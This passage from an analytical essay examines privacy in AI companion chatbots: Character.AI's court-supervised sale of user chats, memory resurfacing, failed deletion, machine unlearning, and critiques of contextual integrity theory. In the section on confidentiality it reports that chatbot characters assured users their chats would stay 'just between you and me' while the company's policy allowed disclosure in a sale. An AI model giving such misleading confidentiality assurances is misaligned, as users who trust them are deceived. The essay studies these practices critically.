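Neither deal was final as of 5 December 2026. The court had moved its hearing on the sales from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the states still opposed them. The company hopes to complete both deals around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

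Leaving out the accounts of under-18s meets one of the states' main demands, but it may not protect every child. The 2.1 million figure counts accounts whose users declared they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). A thirteen-year-old who gave a false birth date could still have her chats sold, unless the company has worked out her age another way.

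### Three statements about confidentiality

The Trustee's objection contrasts the chatbot's assurances with the company's written policy. Smalley reported on it in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes it at length.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the chatbot tell people who asked about confidentiality? | "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" |
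| What did the privacy policy allow? | The company could "disclose certain information" in connection with a "sale of company assets" |
| When did the policy last change? | On 1 July 2026, while the company was apparently "actively seeking to sell its assets" |

Another character, posing as a therapist, told testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The tests don't show how many ordinary users asked about confidentiality or relied on the answer.

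The policy isn't clear either. The Trustee called it "ambiguous" because it allows the company to "disclose" personal information but doesn't mention selling or transferring it. The attorneys general point to another sentence, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company could answer that this sentence describes its ordinary business and that the clause on asset sales is an exception. A lawyer might accept that reading, but a user who had asked her character would have no reason to look for the exception. The asset-sale clause also covers negotiations, so it would allow disclosure to a bidder who bought nothing.

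The date is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the company added the clause in July to prepare for the sale, because an earlier version may have contained something similar. The Trustee therefore asked the company to show what previous versions allowed and how it had told users about the changes.

### If the buyer keeps the service as it is

Suppose Dana's companion is a Character.AI character. If the court approves the sale, Character Technologies becomes the sender of her conversations, and Smirks and Pangs becomes the recipient. The subjects are Dana, her brother and anyone else she has written about. The information includes her messages, her profile and her IP address.

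The transmission principle is a sale under a court order. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November requires an order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period after the sale. These are the terms of the opening bid, and the final terms may differ.

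Friends don't sell what they are told, and nobody expects a stranger to buy her diary. Therapy is a closer precedent, because a successor may take over a retiring therapist's practice and files. But the successor continues the patients' care and owes them the same confidentiality, and patients can go elsewhere. Without those protections, selling the chats is a prima facie violation by the norms of friendship, diaries and therapy. The norms for consumer services are more permissive, since few people mind when a shop's new owner inherits their order history, but an order history reveals far less than Dana's chats.

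Suppose the buyer runs the same characters for the same users, uses the chats only for that purpose and adopts every promise made to users, including the characters' assurances. Dana's companion would have a new provider in the same role. This is close to the case of the therapist's successor, and the main remaining departure is that nobody asked Dana. In the evaluation, the transfer also serves the purpose of the context, because it lets her keep confiding in the same character. It should pass if, before the transfer, the company tells her who the buyer is and gives her a real chance to delete her record.

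The company says this will happen. In its announcement, it denies that the deal is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and says the information is being transferred so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also describes the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, as committed to the platform's existing safety and privacy standards. If so, the buyer should have little difficulty accepting a court order that includes the same commitment.

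However, continuity justifies transferring only the records of people who still use the service. According to the Trustee's filing, the service has about 12 million monthly users worldwide. Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain. Even if every monthly user were an American adult with one account, some 7 million accounts would belong to people who hadn't used the service that month. Some of them will come back, but the buyer would also acquire the intimate records of people who have left for good, which it doesn't need in order to keep anyone's companion running.

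The sale terms that the attorneys general opposed also included the risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. If Dana once wrote about taking all her tablets, her score might help the new operator respond to her next crisis, which is the purpose the company created it for. But if the buyer's marketing staff could see the scores, they would have a list of vulnerable people.

### If the buyer trains other products on the chats

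Suppose instead that the buyer uses Dana's conversations to train a customer-service bot. It would then be receiving them as a developer of unrelated products, which no norm in the four contexts permits. Default training on intimate chats fails the evaluation even when the operator does it to improve the companion, and this training wouldn't improve Dana's companion at all. Users' interest in keeping their characters doesn't help to justify it either, because the buyer could still run the platform without the bot.

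The same reasoning applies to advertisers. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that the sale could let advertising technology firms and data brokers exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans this.

Models already trained on the conversations are a harder case. Jones notes that Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains its models on people's interactions, and these models are part of the sale. Deleting a child's chats doesn't necessarily remove them from a model already trained on them. The states asked the court to exclude from the sale both certain sensitive data and any models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for instance, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo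 had to destroy any models built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13.

Excluding the models would be a stronger remedy than excluding the chats, but it could take away characters that adult users want to keep. The company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from. The court could use these records to identify which models were trained on the chats before deciding whether to exclude any. Disney's licence needs the same check if it covers models trained on chats, even though Disney isn't buying the chats.

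### The case for a sale

Creditors have lent money, supplied services or suffered harm, and a higher sale price means that more of them get paid. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over deaths or mental health harms that they attribute to its chatbot, and any that still have unpaid claims may benefit too. A rule that always put users' privacy ahead of creditors would therefore sometimes favour one group of injured people over another.

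Even if the app, the brand and the models were worth nothing, the winning bid would come to only about $1.70 for each of the 19 million adult US accounts. That figure understates the accounts' importance to the deal, because a companion app that has lost all its users' histories is worth much less. But it suggests that creditors wouldn't lose much if the company deleted the record of a user who asked it to.

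Users have a stronger interest in the sale. They spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to the Trustee's filing. If nobody buys it, they could lose characters they have talked to for years, and most of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed wanted to preserve the memory of their AI relationships. This interest carries particular weight at the evaluation stage because a companion's purpose includes continuing the relationship but not paying the operator's debts.

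Users who want to keep their characters therefore have good reason to support a sale to a company that will keep running the service, but that doesn't justify freeing the buyer from the promises users relied on. In October, Character.AI could argue that strict conditions might drive away the only buyer. By December that risk was smaller, because it had a backup bidder and the cash on offer had more than doubled. Some risk remained, since bidders may have offered more because they expected light conditions.

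### What bankruptcy law asks

Since 2005, American bankruptcy law has restricted the sale of customer data if the company had a policy, still in force on the day it filed for bankruptcy, that prohibited transferring personally identifiable information to unaffiliated parties. The sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve it after appointing an ombudsman and holding a hearing. The court has to consider the circumstances of the sale, and it can't approve it if someone shows that the sale would break another law.

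This is why the word "disclose" and the July update matter so much. Character.AI filed in October, so the rule applies the July version of its policy, even to a message that Dana sent two years earlier under different terms. A bankrupt operator whose policy always allowed sales also faces fewer obstacles under the rule than one that promised never to sell. Contextual integrity starts instead from the norms that held when Dana confided in the chatbot.

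The two approaches also differ in which information they cover. Bankruptcy law defines personally identifiable information mainly as names, contact details and payment cards, so a sentence about antidepressants may not qualify by itself. The Trustee wanted the ombudsman to also consider health data, minors' data and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". That phrase is close to an informational norm, but it omits the recipient and the transmission principle.

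A court could therefore lawfully approve a sale that fails the two-stage test. An old promise never to transfer data could also obstruct a sale that passes it, such as one to a careful successor that most users would welcome. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described bankruptcy as a "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" situation, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Her description goes a little too far, because the states argue that consumer and children's privacy laws still apply. Federal law, for example, bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

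### Limits on use, deletion and fresh consent

The attorneys general objected that the proposed terms did not limit what the buyer could do with the chats. A limit on use is the most valuable condition because it directly addresses the difference between a successor that runs the companion and a buyer that only wants the data. It also protects people who never read the notice, including Dana's brother. The order should let the buyer use old chats only to run the companion and keep users safe, unless the user agrees to other uses.

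Such a limit also has to bind later owners. The states warned that the buyer could pass the data to a related company or a new owner without telling anyone. The limit should also cover a takeover, in which the records don't move. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed, expects the old privacy policy to bind the buyer until users agree to different terms. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as freeing the buyer from that policy, and the court's order could settle whether it applies. However, the November contract says the order must not impose obligations the buyer hasn't accepted, so Smirks and Pangs might withdraw if it does.

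Of the possible conditions on the sale, letting users delete their chats would interfere with it least. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to comply with deletion requests (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Users should be able to delete their chats before the transfer, because afterwards they would have to rely on a company they know almost nothing about. But deletion on request wouldn't protect people who have forgotten their accounts.

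The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude "other sensitive data" as well as children's chats. But removing the intimate conversations would leave Dana with a companion that had a record of her shopping list but not of her illness. Strict limits on use protect those conversations without taking them away from her.

Saubestre would have users opt in to the sale of their data, which goes further than a right to opt out. This comes closest to the norm between friends, who ask before passing on a confidence. But it needs a rule for users who don't reply. If three in ten of the 19 million account holders answered an email, that rule would apply to more than 13 million records. If silence counted as agreement, the buyer would get the chats of people who never saw the message. If it counted as refusal, the process could erase a companion that someone meant to return to.

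The court could avoid this by having an independent custodian hold the old chats. When Dana next opened the app, the new owner would tell her who it was and what it could do with her record, and she could have the record transferred or deleted. If she didn't return within a year, the custodian would delete it. This would cost money and make the accounts less valuable to a buyer, so it is easiest to justify for dormant accounts. For active users, advance notice, a chance to delete and a binding limit on use would be enough for the transfer itself. The buyer would still need their fresh consent before training another product on what they had written.

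## Persistence: memory, resurfacing, deletion and leaving

Selling Character.AI's chats would give them to a new recipient, the kind of change contextual integrity detects best. Other complaints about companion chatbots involve no new recipient. Suppose Dana told her companion in March that she had stopped taking her antidepressants. In September, while she is describing a friend's wedding, it asks whether she is back on them. She tells it to forget the subject, but it asks again a week later. She then stops using the app, and the companion sends her a notification saying it misses her.

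The five parameters show little wrong with any of this. Dana's message in March still has the same subject, sender, recipient and information type, and the companion has kept it in confidence. The question in September only gives the information back to Dana. Keeping the memory against her wishes doesn't share it with anyone new. The server resends stored notes to the model for each reply, but the provider and purpose haven't changed. The notification may contain no information about her at all. Even so, most people would probably think she had good reason to complain.

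### Complaints about memory and leaving

In Azam and colleagues' material, one Reddit user found that a companion chatbot had saved notes about their social anxiety and the effects of a traumatic experience. The user asked it to stop adding memories, then to delete everything and "rewind the tape". The chatbot showed little empathy, and the user deleted the account.

Another user had cleared a chat's history, turned off its away messages and archived it, but on most days the bot still sent a notification inviting them to resume the conversation. "I just want old chats to go away forever," the user wrote, and asked what they were doing wrong. A missed setting or a software fault could explain the notifications, though operators also gain from drawing users back.

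Leaving for another service takes work too. One user who compared stored memories to surveillance at home asked for a platform that ran its model locally. Others recommended alternatives, and one joked that such recommendations were disguised advertisements.

Azam and colleagues conclude that romantic chatbots need "lifecycle governance", meaning privacy protections at every stage from signing up to leaving. They argue that a single notice at registration comes too early, so operators should explain later changes in their data practices and let users keep intimate material out of memory. Operators should also distinguish clearly between hiding a chat, archiving it, deleting it, switching off memory and preventing further contact. These recommendations cover when users need protection, but an operator still needs a norm to decide whether a companion may mention in September what Dana said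 in March.

Azam and colleagues also compared their findings with an earlier list of chatbot harms in *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024). In that study, 13 volunteers discussed a personal topic for 15 minutes each with Meta's Blenderbot and ChatGPT, then gave interviews. The researchers adapted a taxonomy by the legal scholar Daniel Solove and identified nine harms: monitoring, aggregation, linkability, identification, disclosure, insecurity, interrogation, behavioural manipulation and secondary use. They added nine risks, including unauthorised storage, poor transparency and defective consent.

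Azam and colleagues found that this list covered excessive entry requirements, intimate disclosure and perceived surveillance well, but covered failed deletion and difficulty leaving much less well. The study's design probably explains the gap, since participants had little to delete or leave behind after 15 minutes. One participant worried about who would store the data afterwards. Solove's original taxonomy also included intrusion, which can harm privacy without involving any information. Intrusion describes the unwanted notifications better than any of Gumusel and colleagues' nine harms.

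### When a companion should bring something up

Many users want a companion to remember them, so an operator can't solve the problem by erasing everything each night. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One user felt more immersed when a character remembered something unprompted. Others described accurate memories that came up at the wrong moment. Two days after a low mood, one woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked, "are you okay?" Another companion abandoned a life-or-death scene in a story to soothe the user's fear of thunder. One participant preferred that the companion not remember a passing mood at all, but said "one week is enough" if it had to.

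Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep information, permission to use it and permission to mention it. Dana might want her companion to remember the antidepressants and take them into account if she asks about drinking at the wedding, but otherwise never bring them up.

Their procedure, Reconsider, instructs a model to check five things before using a memory:

- whether it is still true and concerns the right person
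- whether the user permits this use
- whether it would improve the reply
- whether this is the right moment
- how much the memory really supports

The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it or asks first.

The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios with five models, producing 400 pairs of replies, one with the procedure and one without. Two other language models judged the pairs. The first chose the Reconsider reply in 146 pairs, the ordinary reply in 85 and neither in 169. The second chose the Reconsider reply in 203, the ordinary reply in 112 and neither in 85. Reconsider's net advantage was 15 percentage points with the first judge and 23 with the second.

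However, much of the advantage may come from the general conversational advice in the longer prompt. In a follow-up with two of the models, the full prompt beat a version without the memory instructions by only about 6 to 8 points. The two judges often disagreed, and no human users rated the replies. The procedure also leaves forbidden memories in the prompt, where the model can still use them by mistake.

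In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) used contextual integrity to study memory in general assistants such as ChatGPT. They interviewed 12 disabled American adults, seven of whom welcomed memory because it saved them from explaining their needs repeatedly. But the assistants also brought up information where it didn't belong. After one participant mentioned having caregivers, the assistant followed every suggestion to drink water with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. When the same person asked about dinner with a friend, they got a warning about a diet they had discussed with a separate persona. Another participant's assistant mistook facts about a client for facts about the participant.

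Taheri and colleagues argue that memory changes the transmission principle, because something a person said for one task becomes available in every later conversation. Two participants judged a reminder by whether it was relevant to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing up the subject.

These judgments are hard to make in advance. Eight participants discussed a control on each message that would set whether the assistant remembers it, and four rejected the idea. One said they couldn't define when a fact would become relevant. Taheri and colleagues conclude that the norm "lives in the future context", when the assistant uses the information, not when the user provides it. The study's twelve participants are too few to show how common these views are, and they were discussing assistants, not companions. But Dana faces the same difficulty, since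 she couldn't have known in March what she would be discussing in September.

### What survives deletion

Suppose Dana stops relying on her companion's judgment and deletes her message. Other copies can survive.

| Copy | What can happen when Dana deletes the message |
|---|---|
| Chat log | The text stays in unused parts of the database file until new data overwrite it |
| Companion's replies | Any reply that repeats or implies the information remains |
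| Memory summaries and extracted facts | They remain unless the operator knows which messages they came from |
| Search index | Lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning remain in the file |
| Backups | They keep the message until the operator replaces them |
| Trained model | Whatever it learned from the message remains |

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that ChatGPT lets users delete whole conversations or remove items from its memory summaries, but that deleting a single prompt does not remove later replies that depend on it. Some memory systems imitate human forgetting by giving old records less weight, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that these records still exist and can be retrieved with the right question.

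Asking the character to forget works even less well. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget, placed in 50 invented conversations. No system fully satisfied more than two of them (1.5%), and most satisfied none. The test was strict, since a system had to stop revealing the information even under trick questions, keep unrelated memories and remain able to learn similar facts. But the failures were often basic. Some systems couldn't delete anything, so they stored the request as another message. This could explain why the Reddit user's request to "rewind the tape" achieved nothing, although the study didn't test companion apps.

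Other messages can also reveal a deleted fact. If Dana deletes the sentence about her antidepressants, her chats may still mention an unused prescription, dizziness and a cancelled appointment with her psychiatrist. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations and surrounded each with indirect evidence. After they deleted the messages that stated the secrets, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the figure was still 39% to 76%. The researchers designed the evidence to reveal the secrets, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary chats.

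*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Its system encrypts every memory with a key that depends on the keys of all the messages the model was given when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to Dana's message therefore makes every summary based on it unreadable, even in backups. In tests, an attacker with all the stored files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, but none with the new system.

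However, the system also destroys memories Dana may want to keep. If a summary draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1% of messages should therefore destroy about 73% of summaries based on 130 messages, but only about 4% of notes based on four. The measured losses were close to this, at 73% when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it took notes from four messages at a time. The operator can write new summaries from the remaining messages. The method can't help if Dana has repeated the information elsewhere, or if the operator has already trained a model on it.

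### Removing a message from a trained model

An operator can delete a training file, but a model trained on it stores no separate copy of Dana's sentence to erase. Engineers call the attempt to remove such data from a trained model "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in a position paper that the term should apply only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. Many methods instead teach a model not to reveal the data, which Yoon and colleagues would call suppression.

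Retraining a large model for each deletion request would cost too much, so engineers adjust the existing one. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that brief further training often reverses the adjustment. In one set of tests, a method reduced a model's accuracy on the text it was supposed to forget from 79% to between 66% and 71%. Training once more on that text restored accuracy to about 77%. Someone who already had Dana's message would gain little by doing this, but training on other text also restored forgotten material, though more slowly. A long series of adjustments could also damage the model's other abilities, and a popular companion app would receive deletion requests constantly.

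A model that passes a deletion check may fail it after being compressed. Operators often compress models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, to make the models cheaper to run. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that compression to four bits per number brought back forgotten content, while compression to eight bits did no harm. No method combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to four-bit compression.

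So an operator that has trained a model on Dana's messages can't honestly promise to erase them completely unless it withdraws the model or retrains it without them.

### A time limit in the transmission principle

A defender of contextual integrity can reply that Dana never gave her companion permission to keep her disclosure forever. Its transmission principle might have been "in confidence, to help me through the next month, and until I ask you to forget it". If so, keeping the memory longer is a violation even though the recipient hasn't changed. The temporal logic that Barth and colleagues used can express such a duty:

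Dana asks for deletion at time *t* ⇒ the operator erases every copy by *t* + 30 days

An operator that ignores her request would be like a bank that shares a customer's information and never sends the required notice. The reply also covers the user who wanted the companion to remember a passing mood for a week at most. It gives operators a reason to track copies from the start, since they can't otherwise meet the deadline.

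But the reply works only if the principle included a limit. Taheri and colleagues' participants could object that the chatbot kept what they said for a single task beyond that task. In March, however, Dana may have expected and wanted the chatbot's memory to last.

A time limit or purpose also can't determine when to raise the subject. If the purpose is "to support Dana", the chatbot may ask about her tablets both when she says she feels dizzy and in the middle of a story about a wedding. Adding "only when she would welcome it" gives the right answer in both cases, but someone still has to judge what she would welcome.

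The condition "until I ask you to forget it" also needs a justification. If it binds the operator only because Dana wants it to, contextual integrity becomes the control theory of privacy that Nissenbaum rejects. The norms of friendship partly justify it. Friends generally drop a painful subject when asked, so a companion that raises it again breaks that norm. But nobody expects a friend to erase a memory on request, so friendship provides no precedent for deletion.

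The case for deletion must therefore come from the evaluation stage, and it is strongest after Dana has left. The operator no longer needs her record to provide companionship, and a leak or sale could still hurt her. A court may require the operator to preserve particular chats as evidence, but this doesn't justify keeping everyone's.

The notification fits the theory least well, because Dana's complaint is mostly that she wanted to be left alone. An analyst could correctly say that the operator is still using her device identifier for a purpose that ended when she left, but that covers only a small part of her complaint.

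### Renegotiating the rules

Communication Privacy Management describes Dana's change of mind more naturally because, in that theory, people revise their privacy rules as a relationship changes. In the theory's terms, Dana proposes a new rule to a co-owner of the information when she tells her companion to forget the subject, and the companion causes boundary turbulence when it asks about her tablets again. The theory also helps explain why the Reddit user with the trauma notes complained about a lack of empathy as well as the memories.

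However, the character can't enforce the new rule, and the operator offers Dana settings instead of negotiating with her. Communication Privacy Management also has no standard for settling a disagreement between co-owners. For example, if Dana asked a human friend to burn old letters about her illness, the friend might reasonably want to keep them.

It therefore explains what has changed for Dana better than contextual integrity does, but it is no better for deciding what the operator owes her. Neither theory helps much with an app that keeps sending messages or is laborious to leave. Azam and colleagues' demand for protection when users leave fills this gap with specific duties. When Dana leaves, the operator should stop contacting her immediately and delete her chats and the memories derived from them by a stated date. It should also tell her when the last backup will expire and whether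 it has trained a model on anything she wrote.

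## Unsettled norms and company power: objections to the framework

A companion that won't forget, or won't let its user leave, is a hard case for contextual integrity because little or no information moves. Several critics think the theory also goes wrong when information does move. Nissenbaum can reply to all of them that an established norm has only presumptive force and can be overturned at the evaluation stage. She argues that a theory that always resisted new flows would be far too conservative, since many are beneficial, and that a theory that only described norms could judge neither the norms nor the practices that break them. How well this reply works depends on the objection.

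### Are companion chatbots too new to judge?

Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, argues that the theory can't assess a technology that upsets the norms and values of the setting it enters. Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, gives the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web as examples. AI companionship is a plausible addition to the list. The argument runs as follows:

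1. Established norms have authority because they developed within a context and serve its purposes.
2. A disruptive technology unsettles both the norms and the values of its context, and new ones take time to form.
3. Norms borrowed from a different context lack this authority, because they developed to serve that context instead.
4. Contextual integrity therefore has nothing to judge the technology by when it arrives, and can assess it only in retrospect.

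The third premise challenges a comparison Nissenbaum made in 2010 between web searches and library records. People use both the web and libraries to look things up in a public store of knowledge, and librarians keep borrowing records strictly confidential, so she concluded that search companies should do the same with queries. Prégent points out that newspapers, television and magazines are also public stores of knowledge, and their norm is open access. An analyst who started from magazines might find nothing wrong with tracking searches. Even an analyst who started from libraries could choose between norms, since the USA Patriot Act let the government obtain librarians' records after the attacks of September 2001. An operator could similarly compare the chatbot that received Dana's message about her antidepressants to a television talk show, where confessions are entertainment.

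Prégent doesn't think the evaluation stage would reliably catch such an error. A practice normally reaches that stage only if the comparison flags it, and a badly chosen comparison may not. The evaluator can also choose convenient values. Nissenbaum says American healthcare exists to relieve suffering and cure illness, but someone looking at how its market works could say it exists to diagnose people efficiently and get drugs on sale quickly. And if a technology has disrupted the values, the evaluator has no settled ones to judge by.

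The point about flagging applies more to Nissenbaum's earlier method than to her current one, which lets an analyst skip the comparison when no good precedent exists. Most of the remaining gap would close if analysts also evaluated any flow for which the only available norms come from another setting, even when the flow fits those norms. The operator would then have to justify what it did with Dana's message even if the talk-show comparison held.

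Prégent's claim about disrupted values is harder to apply to companions, because people who talk to them still want to say difficult things to someone who won't repeat them. Some of the users Chiu and Foote interviewed preferred a companion to a friend because it couldn't gossip. Other questions are new. No friend remembers every word for years, so friendship provides no norm for how long a companion should keep a perfect record, and the objection succeeds there. Prégent also concedes that there is no clear threshold at which a technology becomes disruptive enough to fall outside the theory.

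Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, warns of the opposite risk, that treating AI as new moral ground gives developers an excuse to ignore norms that already apply. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn made a similar point in 1991, when he joked that using a scalpel to rob someone doesn't make the robbery a problem of medical ethics. Mussgnug's main example is the mental health chatbot. Companies offer something comparable to therapy, then share users' disclosures for targeted marketing, which breaks the norms of the service they claim to provide. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, also drew criticism for sharing user data with its own for-profit spin-off, which made customer service software. Mussgnug accepts that developers may depart from an established norm if they justify doing so.

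Prégent recommends that analysts stop comparing practices across two contexts. For companions, this would mean waiting until AI companionship had norms of its own. But operators would go on storing, reading and reusing conversations in the meantime, and people would get used to it. By the time a retrospective analysis was possible, the companies under examination would have largely set the norms. Norms borrowed from other contexts are imperfect evidence, but they come from people who didn't have a product to sell.

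### Can two careful analysts disagree?

Two conscientious analysts could apply contextual integrity to the same operator and the same chats, disagree about whether there was a violation, and be unable to tell from the theory which of them is right. Critics expect this to happen often, because people dispute both the norms and the values used in the evaluation, and nothing determines how much weight each value gets.

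*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) quotes an early version of this objection from the legal scholar Michael Birnhack, who wrote in 2011 that many steps of the method call for value judgments, which depend on "the eyes of the beholder". Birnhack also praised Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context*, saying that it "breaks new paths". The sociologist James Rule is harsher in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019). He argues that most norms are volatile and disputed, especially in areas that change as quickly as privacy, and that thinkers tend to adopt whichever reading suits the views they already hold. He suspects that policymakers like the theory because this flexibility helps them calm disputes between companies and privacy advocates without telling either side that it has lost.

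The number of steps makes the problem worse. Suppose an analyst has to identify the context, choose the norm, select the relevant values and weigh them. If two analysts have an 80% chance of agreeing at each step, and agreement at one step is independent of agreement at the others, they agree on all four only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

But analysts can disagree about a step and still reach the same verdict. One might regard Dana's companion as a friend and another as a therapist, and both would object if an advertiser or a merely curious employee read about her medication. Diamantis suggests that contextual integrity may have no clear-cut violations, since anyone judging a flow must always ask whether efficiency, security or some other value excuses it. That claim is too strong for cases like these, but it is more reasonable for routine grading of replies, where the verdict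 does change with the context.

Other theories share this problem. Lawyers can argue at length about whether a hurried click counts as consent. Diamantis accepts this but replies that indeterminacy comes in degrees. Under a consent theory, a company that never disclosed a practice has plainly violated privacy, without any further balancing.

Birnhack (2024) defends a version of the control theory in the paper *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)*, but admits that people have little control over data-driven companies in practice. A strict control rule would require Dana to get her brother's permission before asking a friend how to help him with his illness. That answer is definite, but probably wrong. Contextual integrity takes into account that people seek advice about their relatives, but it leaves some uncertainty about how much they may say.

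Nissenbaum's general reply is weak here because analysts also disagree at the evaluation stage. That stage does require them to state their reasons, though. An operator that defends training on intimate chats has to say whose interests the training serves and how it helps people confide, and others can check those claims.

### Why courts might favour companies

Uncertainty might not matter much if it helped both sides equally. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that in court it would help companies. The method comes from legal realism, a school of thought that predicts what judges will actually decide instead of asking what the law ideally requires. Diamantis assumes that the judges are neutral and do their best to apply the theory, which makes the prediction more troubling:

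1. A complex and uncertain test favours whoever can pay for better lawyers and experts.
2. In privacy cases, that is usually the company, which also designed the product, wrote its policy and has coordinated allies in other courtrooms.
3. Mistakes in the company's favour tend to become permanent, while mistakes against it don't.
4. Courts that applied contextual integrity would therefore shrink people's privacy over time.

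The participants would disagree about what the context is. Nissenbaum compares a Google user to a researcher in a library. Google would probably describe the same person as a customer, and advertisers and the owners of the listed websites would have their own descriptions. Diamantis argues that all of them may be partly right, since every participant helps to create a social context, so a neutral judge can't simply adopt the user's description.

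Winning the argument about context may not help the user either, because the company may be able to use the same comparison to justify collecting more data. Diamantis recently had to hand over a driving licence to get a library card for a son, and giving a false ID would have been a felony in Iowa. If Google is like a library, perhaps it may demand a licence before every search. Similarly, if a user persuades a court that her chatbot is like a therapist, the operator may reply that it can record her name and date of birth because clinics do.

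The evaluation stage can answer this objection, because a norm should apply in a new setting only if the reasons for it apply there too. A library wants its books back, and a clinic has to avoid giving one patient another's prescription. These reasons don't apply to a companion chatbot, which neither lends nor prescribes anything. But the judge has to accept this argument over the one from the company's lawyers, which is the step Diamantis worries about.

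The third premise describes what Diamantis calls a one-way ratchet. A company that loses can change its product slightly and return to court, but a user who loses can't change what happened to her. Suppose a court wrongly allows a harmful practice one time in ten. If the company tries ten versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly allowed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Once a court has approved a practice, people start to expect it, and under contextual integrity that expectation counts as evidence of a norm.

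Companies can achieve the same result without going to court if they move slowly enough. An operator might first keep chats so that the companion remembers them, then let staff read a sample, then train on them by default, and finally use them to choose advertisements. Users who would have rejected the last step at the start may accept each one as a small change from the one before. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that this already happens in American privacy law, where the test of what is allowed becomes whatever people will tolerate. Nissenbaum admitted in 2010 that her framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but she hoped that the social structure of each context would be robust enough to prevent such shifts.

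Diamantis is predicting, not reporting how courts have ruled, and doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better. Contextual integrity might erode privacy more slowly than the consent rules that companies already exploit. Its defenders can also dispute the company's description of the context. Nissenbaum warned in 2011 that thinking of the internet as mainly a commercial enterprise seriously limits what people can demand for their privacy. If an operator advertises "a friend who is always there", the user's lawyer can quote the slogan against it, though the operator may well market the product as entertainment in its next campaign.

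Diamantis suggests three repairs. The theory could give priority to one party's view of the context, rank the values used in the evaluation, or forbid certain practices even if people get used to them. Giving priority to the user's view would help counter a company's attempts to label the context to suit itself, but people who talk to the same chatbot character may disagree about whether they are confessing or writing a story. If the theory ranked values, judges would still have to decide what "dignity" means.

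Fixed prohibitions suit companion chatbots best. Lawmakers could use the theory to conclude that operators shouldn't choose advertisements based on what people confide, and then ban the practice. A judge would only have to decide whether the operator had done it, however much users' expectations had gradually changed. Diamantis doubts that a theory with such fixed rules would still be contextual integrity, but nothing in the evaluation stage prevents lawmakers from turning its conclusions into statutes. A more practical worry is that companies can also influence legislators, probably more easily than judges.

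### Manufactured expectations

A company can weaken a norm faster through context gaming, which means making a questionable information flow look normal. The objection to contextual integrity is that its comparison stage relies on people's expectations, and a company can produce the expectations it needs because it controls the screen, the default settings and the character's lines.

A trusted setting can shape what users accept without any deception. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise interviews in which American high-school students often assumed that software was safe because their school had adopted it. The researchers called this a "school halo effect". They also noted that students who seemed to accept the software may only have been complying, because they had to use it. A companion that looks and talks like a counsellor benefits from a similar trust in therapy. An operator could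 then survey its users, find that they are comfortable telling the character about their health, and present the result as proof that its data practices fit their norms.

Apthorpe's talk at the June 2026 symposium compared how contextual integrity and data minimisation handle context gaming. Data minimisation resists it because changing what users expect doesn't make data any more necessary. But a company can get around data minimisation by defining its purpose so broadly that almost any data becomes necessary. Apthorpe concluded that the two approaches' weaknesses mostly don't overlap, so each can find problems the other misses.

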